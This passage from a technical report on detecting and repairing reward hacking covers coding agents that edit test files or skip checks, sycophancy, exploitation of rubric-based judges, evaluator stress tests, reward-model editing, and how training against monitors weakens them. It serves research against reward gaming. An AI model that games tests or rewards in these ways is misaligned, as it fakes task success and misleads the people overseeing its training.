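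Reward terms that look harmless individually can also cause problems in combination. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that several changes had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery has a covariance of −0.20 with the primary reward and, after weighting, 0.15 with each of two new signals. Adding one signal brings the total to −0.05, so flattery still declines, but adding both brings it to 0.10, so flattery grows. The component table should therefore use the full reward at its actual weights.

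A reward can't be split into a share for each term when the terms are multiplied together. For example, if a badly formatted answer earns zero no matter how many tests it passes, the format check has no separate share of the reward. A team can score the same rollouts with and without the check, but the difference will depend on the other terms.

### Holding the declared terms fixed

Another method regresses the declared terms out of the reward and asks which metrics still correlate with what remains. A partial correlation does this for the metric as well as the reward. With tokens as the quantity held fixed, running time gives

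[−0.35 − 0.90 × (−0.39)] / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.39²)] = 0.001 / 0.40 ≈ 0.00.

The same calculation for edits to test files gives 0.47 / 0.92 ≈ 0.51. This is slightly higher than the original 0.45 because the penalty had added variation to the reward that was unrelated to the edits.

For a fair gap, the team should also hold tokens fixed in the correlation with the outcome. If tokens correlate −0.11 with the outcome and 0.40 with the number of files read, the results are:

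| Metric | With R, tokens fixed | With Y, tokens fixed | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to test files | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Running time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Files read | 0.54 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.14 |

After adjusting for the reward's declared terms, running time is no longer flagged, but the number of files read is. Reading files uses tokens, so the token penalty had hidden part of the link between reading and visible-test scores. The new flag again raises the suspicion that some of those files are the visible tests. Adjusting for declared terms can therefore reveal suspicious correlations as well as rule out harmless ones.

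Regressing every declared term out of the reward would leave a remainder of zero, because together the terms make up the whole reward, so the team has to choose which ones to remove. A sensible rule is to remove the terms that designers added for their own sake, such as penalties, and keep those that serve as proxies for success, such as the share of visible tests passed.

Errors in the log can leave part of a correlation that the reward creates by design, even after controlling for the logged quantity. Suppose the reward penalizes the exact token count, but the log records only an estimate with a reliability of 0.8. The estimate correlates 0.80 with running time and −0.35 with the reward, and the partial correlation between running time and the reward becomes −0.12, just above the query's minimum. A penalty that starts only above some limit leaves a similar remainder, because a straight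 line through the raw count fits it badly. Logging the penalty as the reward code computed it avoids both problems.

A more basic failure, which has no such remedy, is that regression removes everything that works through the declared term, including gaming. Suppose that the agent saves tokens by skipping the checks it should run before finishing, and that the number of skipped checks correlates −0.90 with tokens and 0.35 with the reward. Its partial correlation with the reward, controlling for tokens, is about zero, as it is for running time. The two metrics have identical statistics apart from their signs, yet a shorter running time is a harmless by-product of using fewer tokens, while skipping checks is an unintended way to use fewer.

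### Comparing with the reference policy

The reference policy can help with this case, because its rollouts show how a metric depended on a declared term before optimisation. Suppose they took about 10 seconds plus 2 seconds for every thousand tokens. If training reduces the average rollout from 30,000 tokens to 20,000, running time should fall from 70 seconds to 50. If it falls to 25 seconds, the reduction in tokens explains less than half of the drop, and skipping a slow test suite might account for the rest.

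Comparing a policy with an earlier one shows that it has changed but not whether the change is good. A better policy also differs from the old one, perhaps because it has learned to run only the relevant tests. Pan and colleagues measured how well distance from a trusted policy identifies bad behaviour in simulated traffic and pandemic control. Their detectors classified policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing each with a policy that people had judged acceptable. The detectors measured how much the two policies' choices differed in the same situations, using either the average difference or the range of differences over a rollout.

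Each detector's score was how often it ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The one that did best on the pandemic task, at 88.1%, reached only 57.1% on a traffic task. These figures are rough, with 10 to 23 policies per task, but no single distance measure was reliable across tasks. To decide which flags are gaming, it makes more sense to compare particular relationships, such as seconds per thousand tokens, than to measure how much the whole policy has changed.

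### Why an exemption list is dangerous

If a team deleted the metrics listed in its register from every report, it would remove many false alarms. But it would also hide skipped checks if somebody had listed them under the token penalty, and nobody would be watching the declared terms themselves, which a policy can game and designers can overweight.

Even a small misplaced reward can keep an agent from pursuing its final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward function that values an instrumental goal, one that matters only because it leads to something else. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward, M, but commits the agent to a very long time in another state. The faulty proxy also gives a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, where a policy can average M/20 per step by staying put. If a trip to the final goal took 100 steps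 and earned no other reward, it would average only M/100 per step. The best policy under this proxy therefore never leaves the instrumental goal. A team that didn't check time spent there for gaming, because the reward encourages it by design, would miss the main symptom.

Each exempt metric therefore needs its own check of whether more of it, or less if it is penalised, still improves the outcome or at least harms it no more than the designers accepted. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens. The designers have then accepted a loss of one percentage point in tests passed for every thousand tokens saved. The team can regress the outcome on token count in each window, after centring both by prompt and step. Early in training, rollouts that use a thousand fewer tokens might pass the same share of hidden tests. Later, they might pass just as many visible tests but three percentage points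 fewer hidden ones, which is three times the loss the designers accepted.

An alarming slope is stronger evidence here than a reassuring one, because agents that get stuck on a bug tend to use many tokens and then fail. Those failures make short rollouts look better than they are and can hide the harm from cutting corners. A counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of a rollout and leaves the rest alone, can separate the effect of getting stuck from the effect of cutting corners.

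The check also needs an outcome metric that changes when gaming does damage. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A rise in thumbs-up ratings could therefore have passed a check against either the offline evaluations or the trial results.

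### Rewards without a formula

A learned reward model has no explicit list of the terms it rewards. Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and nobody can observe the first two separately. They therefore built a test environment in which they add the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a phrase of blessing. The chosen feature is a known example of something the designers of an ordinary run would never have meant to reward.

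The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings tested. How soon it did so depended on how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps, measured by an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that successful and unsuccessful answers were equally likely to contain the feature. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 116 in the three runs with ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, and after step 450 in the runs with ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. If this pattern holds more widely, the query may have trouble detecting the features that are exploited soonest, because they may be associated with success, and their correlation with the outcome keeps the gap small. A feature associated with failure has a large gap once it correlates with the reward, but the policy takes longer to exploit it.

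A judge with a rubric is easier to audit because each criterion is stated explicitly and has a weight. But the policy can exploit either the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. To isolate the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues compare the training judge's grades with those of a panel of stronger judges, using the same answers and rubric. They also compare the stronger judges' verdicts with and without the rubric to isolate the rubric's effect.

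For the judge's mistakes, they define an exploitation rate. At each checkpoint, 25 training iterations apart, they take the criteria that the training judge has newly started to credit and calculate

exploitation rate = weight of those that all three panel judges reject / weight of all those newly credited.

The experiment used two subjects, medicine and science, and two training judges, with one policy trained for each combination. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria before training. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

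| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the rate conservative, but the rate may still overstate gaming. A criterion that the training judge credits through ordinary grading error also counts as new, so some of the initial 39% probably has nothing to do with optimisation. The rate can also rise because genuine improvements run out while mistaken credits continue at the same pace. Comparing the rates for the two training judges is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone.

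Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. Of 53,447 mistakes, 36.0% involved a criterion with several requirements of which the answer met only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. In all three cases, the answer earned credit on a declared term of the reward in an unintended way, and the weaker judge allowed this about seven times as often.

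Training with a stronger judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge when grading with the rubric, but not when grading without it. Ratings of overall quality without the rubric, on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weaker judge. They fell by 0.95 and 0.31 after training with the stronger judge.

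To find out what the rubrics paid for, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what each asked the judge to check. This amounts to a register for rubrics. Most criteria reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A few reward the absence of something, such as an error. Within prompts, the two groups behaved very differently:

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training | Correlation with length | Correlation with number of false claims |
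|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | about 0 | −0.08 |

The share of criteria satisfied rose most for safety notices, such as disclaimers advising the reader to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These notices are easy to add and require no knowledge of the case.

The false claims show that a by-product can be harmful. Satisfying more presence criteria was correlated with more false claims, but not with a higher share of false claims (a correlation of −0.01). The most likely explanation is that longer answers contain more claims of every kind. A register could correctly list the number of claims as an expected by-product of covering more facts, but an exemption based on that entry would hide the errors. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and they had only one training run for each configuration.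 Reweighting the two kinds of criteria and training again would directly test their explanation.

They also propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers when given the rubric, and the measure compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. In each run, this difference had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. It can help a team decide when to stop training, but it cannot identify which feature raises the reward.

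A poor rubric and a poor judge need different repairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that existing methods act during training and leave a rubric's defects in place, and it proposes repairing the rubric before training. That would help when criteria are missing, but a judge that accepts half an answer needs to be replaced or given stricter instructions.

### Where intent decides

All these methods take the designers' intent as given. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes gaming as maximising measured performance while violating what the designer intended, but the log records only the measured performance. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues formally define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, so no reward function is hackable on its own.

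Their cleaning robot gets a proxy reward of 1 for each room it cleans. If the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, any two rooms are worth more than any one, so switching from one fixed cleaning plan to another cannot raise the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen, but is worth only 2.5 to the owner. The robot, the proxy reward and every logged rollout could be the same in both cases, with only the owner's values differing.

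The same question arises in the glucose simulation used by Pan and colleagues, who trained policies to minimise a patient's health risk. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the patient's expected cost, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. By that measure, the larger models' treatment was worse. For a patient who can barely afford insulin, the policy has gamed a poor proxy, but a doctor who wanted the lowest risk regardless of price would call it a success and list insulin use in the register as an expected by-product.

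Measuring an outcome does not avoid this choice, because somebody has to decide what to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed even the judges that had no rubric to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Most patients would probably agree with that ranking. But a specialist who wants to see every possible diagnosis, and can discard the wrong ones, might prefer the trained model. For that reader, some of the extra length would be what the reward was meant to encourage.

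## How is a flag confirmed, and what is done about it?

A flag that passes every check on the log is still only a correlation. Edits to test files might raise the share of visible tests passed, or they might just be common in rollouts that pass more of those tests for another reason. To find out which, a team can change the metric in finished rollouts without changing the substance of the work, then score them again. If the reward changes but the outcome doesn't, the reward depends on the metric itself.

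### Changing one thing and scoring again

For the coding agent in the earlier examples, the change is easy to make. The team takes rollouts that edited test files, puts the original files back, and reruns both sets of tests on the same program. Suppose the share of visible tests passed falls from 0.90 to 0.55, while the share of hidden tests passed stays at 0.50. The edits were then worth 0.35 in reward and contributed nothing to the outcome. Other results would point elsewhere:

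| Reward | Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| moves | stays the same | the reward pays for something that does not help |
| moves | moves the opposite way | the reward pays for something harmful |
| moves | moves the same way | the metric is part of good work, or the outcome measure shares the reward's bias |
| stays the same | stays the same | the metric only accompanies whatever the reward pays for |

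An intervention can also separate cases that look identical in the log. Under the token penalty, running time and skipped checks had the same statistics apart from their signs. Adding a pause to a rollout lengthens its running time but uses no tokens, so neither the reward nor the outcome changes. If the team resumes a rollout where the agent skipped a check and makes it run that check, the token penalty grows, but the program may pass more hidden tests. Running time is therefore a harmless by-product, while skipping checks saves tokens but can make the program worse.

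Written answers are harder to edit without changing their meaning. A judge may also give the same text different scores, so one edit scored once is weak evidence.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, automate this kind of edit for answers scored by a judge. For each answer y, their program writes five versions that change the format and keep the content, for example by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullet points. The number of tokens stays within 5% of the original, so that length does not affect the comparison. Five further versions keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract its main points. With J for the judge's score, the test computes

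Δ_format = J(y) − average J of the reformatted versions,
Δ_content = J(y) − average J of the reworded versions,
G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer with G above 0.6 counts as gaming. Akter and colleagues chose this threshold on a separate set of answers that people had labelled.

Two of the paper's examples show how the test works and where the ratio G fails. The judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10, and people gave it 7.9. Its Δ_format was 0.08 and its Δ_content 0.15, so G was 0.35. A repetitive summary full of bullet points and headers got 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. Its Δ_format was 0.31 and its Δ_content −0.12, which makes G about 1.6, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. That range holds only if neither difference is negative. If Δ_content had been −0.35, G would have been negative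 and the repetitive summary would have passed. Checking the two differences separately is safer.

An automatic audit checks that each new version keeps the meaning of the original. One language model must score the similarity of the two texts above 0.85, and another must give a probability above 0.7 that each text implies the other. Summaries must also keep most of the names and other key entities. About 94% of reformatted versions and 92% of reworded ones passed, and people who checked a sample agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of cases. How strict the audit is affects how well the system detects gaming. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that people also labelled as gaming, and recall is the share of labelled gaming that the system flagged.

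| Similarity and implication thresholds | Precision | Recall | False alarms among honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.60 | 68.2% | 82.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.85 and 0.70 | 74.2% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 80.1% | 71.3% | 3.1% |

In 2.6% of versions, the audit found no problem but human raters noticed a change in meaning. The test's scores were unreliable for these versions, correlating only 0.31 with the human labels. Most audit failures involved heavily compressed summaries. When the audit's result is uncertain, people check a sample of 50, which took about 25 minutes in a training run with ten checkpoints (saved copies of the model).

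Because the reworded versions must pass the same audit, Δ_content mostly measures how the judge reacts to wording rather than to content quality. To test whether its judge rewards substance, a team should also deliberately damage the content, for instance by deleting a necessary fact, and check that the score falls.

The paper also derives a lower bound on how far the judge overrates a flagged answer. At the threshold of 0.6, ignoring audit mistakes, the bound is 1.5 × Δ_content minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for changes in meaning. With the full allowance, the bound is positive only if Δ_content is above 0.10, so it doesn't show that the judge overrated the repetitive summary. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the judge does not underrate the reformatted version.

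### How accurate is the stress test?

Akter and colleagues tested language models on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and writing long answers to questions with citations. They combined these with two sizes of Llama 3, two training methods and two judges, which gave 32 conditions, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of answers. The paper gives two sets of overall results, 74.2% precision with 78.6% recall, and 71.7% precision with 75.2% recall. The lower figures are more credible, because the higher ones equal those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge and so cannot be the average. With the lower figures and the reported gaming rate of 17.1%, the system would catch about 129 of the 171 gamed answers in every 1,000 and raise about 51 false alarms.

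Three detectors achieved this accuracy together. One is the stress test, another tracks the correlation between judge and human scores, and the third checks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Their joint F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.734. Removing the stress test lowered it to 0.694, a larger drop than from removing either of the others.

Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 reinforcement learning environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and grid mazes, but these figures are not evidence for the stress test. They come from six detectors for which Shihab and colleagues had already published the same results in 2025. The detectors look for signs such as unusual reward patterns or a falling correlation with the true reward. As described, none of them changes the simulated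 physics and scores the policy again. In principle, the stress test suits such environments well, because a policy that loses its reward after a small change to the physics was probably exploiting a bug.

The three-detector system raised its alarm a median of three checkpoints before people began to prefer the model's answers less than half the time. Half of the lead times were between two and four checkpoints. In the summarisation runs, the correlation between judge and human scores fell over ten checkpoints from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama. The alarms came at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 with Llama, both from the correlation tracker, which needs fresh human scores, rather than the stress test. Both fell within the first five checkpoints, which the paper's protocol reserves for calibration. A team following the protocol would have had no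 alarm until the sixth checkpoint at the earliest, so the three-checkpoint lead needs confirmation.

The stress test can find only what its edits change. A fabricated citation is just as false in bullet points as in a paragraph, and the judge may like it equally well in both. On 150 examples of each of three such behaviours, the stress test found few, and the correlation tracker found most:

| Behaviour | Found by stress test | Found by correlation tracker | Found by all three detectors |
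|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless of truth | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Fabricated citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The results also apply only to judges that stay fixed during training. In practice, a flagged metric needs an edit designed for it, because a general format test gives no information about edits to test files.

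### Learning what a reward model prefers

Sometimes a team has a flag but no clear idea of what the reward model is responding to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two answers to the same prompt and suggest what might have earned one of them the higher score, such as a step-by-step layout. To test the explanation, another model adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the addition raises the reward model's score and the removal lowers it.

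The explainer first trains on 4,825 examples labelled by GPT-4o, then on explanations for another 4,000 pairs of answers, learning to favour explanations that passed over those that did not. For one reward model, FsfairX, the best explainer's suggestions passed in both directions 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' suggestions passed between 38% and 48% of the time, well above the quarter or so expected if every edit moved the score up or down at random. More than half of their plausible explanations still failed, which is a good reason to test any explanation of a flag before acting on it.

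An edit can also change more than intended. In one example from He and colleagues, someone asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring answer confusingly mentions wings before concluding that cattle do not naturally fly. To test a preference for direct answers, the editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. The addition made the answer more direct, but also clearer and more accurate. Two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for making only the intended change, though one of them had written the edits.

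The test measures only the reward, so it cannot distinguish a bias from a sensible preference. To find biases, He and colleagues kept explanations that passed in both directions and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six candidates, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's own details. To correct these, the researchers added each feature to answers that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. They mixed between 528 and 811 such pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones, and trained a control model on the same total number of ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of bias and hacking and on JudgeBench, a test of general ability.

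| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | original | 70.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| | control | 74.8% | 65.1% | 59.4% |
| | targeted | 77.8% | 70.4% | 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | original | 70.2% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| | control | 76.2% | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| | targeted | 78.7% | 74.5% | 62.2% |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | original | 76.9% | 75.8% | 70.7% |
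| | control | 77.6% | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| | targeted | 78.0% | 76.6% | 70.3% |

Without the control, the targeted data would seem more effective than they are, because ordinary data alone produced more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench for every model. The targeted data added another 2.5 to 3 points for the first two models and 0.4 for Skywork. On JudgeBiasBench, they added 4 to 5 points for the first two models but again very little for Skywork.

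### Reading matched rollouts

Somebody should also read the rollouts behind a flag. It makes sense to start with those that have a high reward and a high value of m, since training will make these more common. Reading only these can mislead, because any set of top-scoring rollouts has striking features, and a reader who expects gaming will tend to find it.

The reader should compare each high-m rollout with a low-m rollout from the same prompt and training step that had about the same outcome. If a group of eight rollouts has no close match, the reader can take one from a neighbouring step. Because the two did equally good work, any difference in reward needs another explanation. Someone else should hide the scores and shuffle the order before the reader notes the exact lines that seem to have earned the reward. He et al. use a similar step before their automatic edits. A language model quotes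 short phrases that show the suspected feature in each answer, and they drop the explanation if both answers have that feature.

The reader might find that the coding agent weakened the tests in 17 of 20 rollouts with many test edits, and updated them in the other three because the task required it. The team would then know that it must protect the tests without forbidding all edits. Twenty pairs are enough to recognise a common trick, but not to rule out a rare one. If none of the 20 showed gaming, up to 14% of such rollouts could still contain it, at 95% confidence.

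Two people should read at least some of the pairs independently. In the reinforcement learning data from Akter and colleagues, experts agreed well on whether an agent had tampered with its own reward signal (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less on whether its behaviour departed from the designers' intent (0.76).

### Repairing the data or the reward function

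The right response depends on where the fault is, and the data pipeline is the easiest place to check. If all the gaming comes from a few tasks with writable test files or wrong reference answers, the team can fix or remove those tasks and leave the reward function alone. This takes some engineering time and may mean losing some training data. Filtering out flagged outputs is a cruder version of the same repair. In the language model experiments by Akter and colleagues, filtering raised the share of comparisons in which human raters preferred the trained model from 52.1% to 56.3%, and added 2.4% to training time.

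If the fault is in the reward function, the team can change the term that rewards the behaviour. For example, it can score every program against a clean copy of the tests, so that the agent gains no reward by editing its own copy. The main drawback is that rewards from before and after the change are no longer comparable, so the team has to rescore old rollouts. It may also need to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the gaming.

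When no clean change is available, a penalty may help. In the same experiments, reducing the scores of flagged answers by 20% raised the win rate to 60.4%. Extra training without the detector raised it only to 54.2%, so most of the gain came from the penalty. But a penalty also lowers the scores of honest answers that the detector flags by mistake, and it can discourage useful behaviour such as updating tests when a task requires it.

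For reinforcement learning environments, Akter and colleagues compared several remedies:

| Remedy | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on behaviour | 28.1% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Rebalanced reward | 32.4% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Several objectives in the reward | 41.3% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| All combined | 54.6% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

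Even combined, the remedies left nearly half of the hacking in place. Shihab and colleagues warn that the trade-offs are harder outside controlled experiments, partly because false alarms also cause problems.

### Editing a reward model

A learned reward model has no term to rewrite, but a team can sometimes edit its last layer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this for models that compute the reward as w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They train a small network to estimate attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy from h. For one attribute, with estimate z, let C be the list of covariances between z and each entry of h. The covariance between the reward and the attribute is then w·C. The edit replaces w with

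w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C,

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. Multiplying both sides by C gives w′·C = (1 − λ) w·C, so an edit with λ = 0.7 leaves 30% of the original covariance. Since an attribute's covariance with the reward determines how fast training increases it, the edit directly weakens the pressure towards that attribute, as far as z measures it correctly.

Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, they apply the edits for attributes that covary most with the reward and whose edits change the scores most. With 200 examples, this selection matched the one from the full dataset in 97% of trials. Unlike the standing query, the selection uses no outcome data, so it cannot show whether an attribute should be rewarded. People have to decide that when they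 list the attributes.

Averaged over five reward models, combining several edits worked better than a single edit or retraining with an existing method called RRM:

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained with RRM | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

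Arena-StyleConflict collects cases where style and human preference conflict. The edits brought the largest gain there, but the edited models still chose correctly only about half the time.

The improvement carried over to training. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward model and 285 after training on the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the trained model's answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. A Llama model's answers were almost the same quality with both, but they were shorter and less sycophantic with the edited one. The edit takes little computation, but it requires a reward model with a linear last layer, a list of suspected attributes and rewritten answers to learn them from.

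### Repairing the reward with human comparisons

When people can recognise bad behaviour but cannot write a rule against it, they can compare rollouts instead. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designers' reward and add a learned correction, g. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, ask people to compare its rollouts with those of a reference policy, and fit g to the people's choices.

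The fitting method favours small, targeted corrections. If the original reward already ranks a pair of rollouts correctly, the method keeps g close to zero on both. If the ranking is wrong, the method keeps g close to zero on the better rollout, so most of the correction lowers the reward of the worse one. Suppose a racing game gives 10 points for circling through checkpoints and 6 for finishing the race, but people prefer the finish. The method would subtract more than 4 points from circling rather than add them to finishing. This suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual fault. They relax these restrictions over successive rounds in case that assumption is wrong.

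In tests on environments known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the experiments simulated human choices with a statistical model of preferences, so it is unknown how much human labour the method needs in practice. Each round also requires retraining the policy.

### Staying closer to the reference policy

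The quickest response is to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the reference policy or return to an earlier checkpoint, and neither requires a diagnosis. This limits gaming for the reasons given with the bounds on true reward, but it limits real improvement too. It also depends on a good reference policy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their method for cases where the reference is not good enough to stay close to. This response works best as a temporary measure while the team looks for the fault.

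After any repair, the team should repeat the intervention and compare the results from before and after the repair. If restoring the original test files no longer lowers the reward, the incentive to change them is gone. The policy may keep changing them for a while, though, because the new reward doesn't necessarily discourage it.

### Keeping some metrics out of training

A flagged metric is a tempting penalty because the team already measures it. But adding it to the reward ends its use as an independent check. Suppose the new reward is R′ = R − c × m. Its covariance with the metric is

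Cov(m, R′) = Cov(m, R) − c × Var(m).

For edits to test files, the correlation with the old reward was 0.45. If R and m both have a standard deviation of 1, setting c to 0.45 makes the new correlation zero. The query would then stop flagging the metric on the same rollouts, before the policy had changed. Later, a fall in m would show that the penalty had reduced the number of edits, but not whether the policy had stopped gaming. The team can still check whether fewer edits go with better outcomes, as it would for any declared term, but it needs other metrics to look for gaming.

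The same concern applies to detectors. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less effective. Such training can still be worthwhile, since the paper also reports that better-designed monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to zero in a medical chat task and a biography-writing task. But a team needs a separate measurement to know whether the training has worked. When Akter and colleagues used their detector to adjust training, the human win rate was the convincing evidence because it did not depend on the detector's own count.

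Before training starts, a team can divide its metrics into those that may later enter the reward and those that are held out of it. The held-out metrics should include the outcome measure and at least one metric for each kind of gaming the team expects. Choosing checkpoints or training settings by a held-out metric also selects for it, so the team should do this rarely. If a held-out metric has to enter the reward, the team should first find a replacement and record both for a while, to learn how the new one behaves before relying on it.

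## What has this kind of monitoring caught?

None of the studies in this section tests the standing query itself. Each did part of what the query does, and a full test would need a "yes" in all three columns of this table.

| Case | Compares a metric with the reward | Compares it with a separate outcome | Searches many metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in reward models | yes | roughly, through preference labels | no, length only |
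| Shortcuts in preference data | no | yes, through preference labels | yes, hundreds |
| Biases planted in a judge | yes | no | yes |
| A coding agent trained on live use | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Teachers who cheated on tests | yes, with score gains | yes, with whether the gains lasted | no, only patterns in pupils' answers |

The teacher case is the closest example of this kind of monitoring catching something. It has nothing to do with machine learning, but a second test later confirmed the flags. The work on length is almost as close, but it examined only one metric, which people already suspected. Akter and colleagues ran a correlation tracker alongside their stress test, but it compared the judge's scores with human scores and didn't include a third metric.

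### Length in reward models

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models learned from three preference datasets. The Llama models are small and dated by current standards, but few later studies separate the effect of one metric on the reward as clearly.

| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
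|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | human raters | upvotes | a model prompted to write better and worse answers |
| Average length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Correlation of length with reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

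To calculate the share of the reward gain not due to length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. The weighted average of these differences is the gain at constant length, and dividing it by the total gain gives the share. On WebGPT, this share was 2%, so the other 98% of the gain came from answers getting longer.

That figure is uncertain because the WebGPT answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, which left few answers of similar length to compare. A second run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model kept the average answer at 120 tokens, and length still explained all but 15.1% of the gain. The share not due to length may be higher on Stack partly because those answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

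The last two rows of the table can be used to roughly estimate the correlation gap. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt, which has the same effect as centring. The preference labels give a rough r(m,Y). If length and quality are normally distributed, and the longer answer wins in a share p of pairs, the correlation between them is sin(π(p − ½)). This correlation is 0.18 for WebGPT, 0.30 for Stack and 0.40 for RLCD. The gaps are therefore 0.54, 0.25 and 0.27, and the query would flag length on all three.

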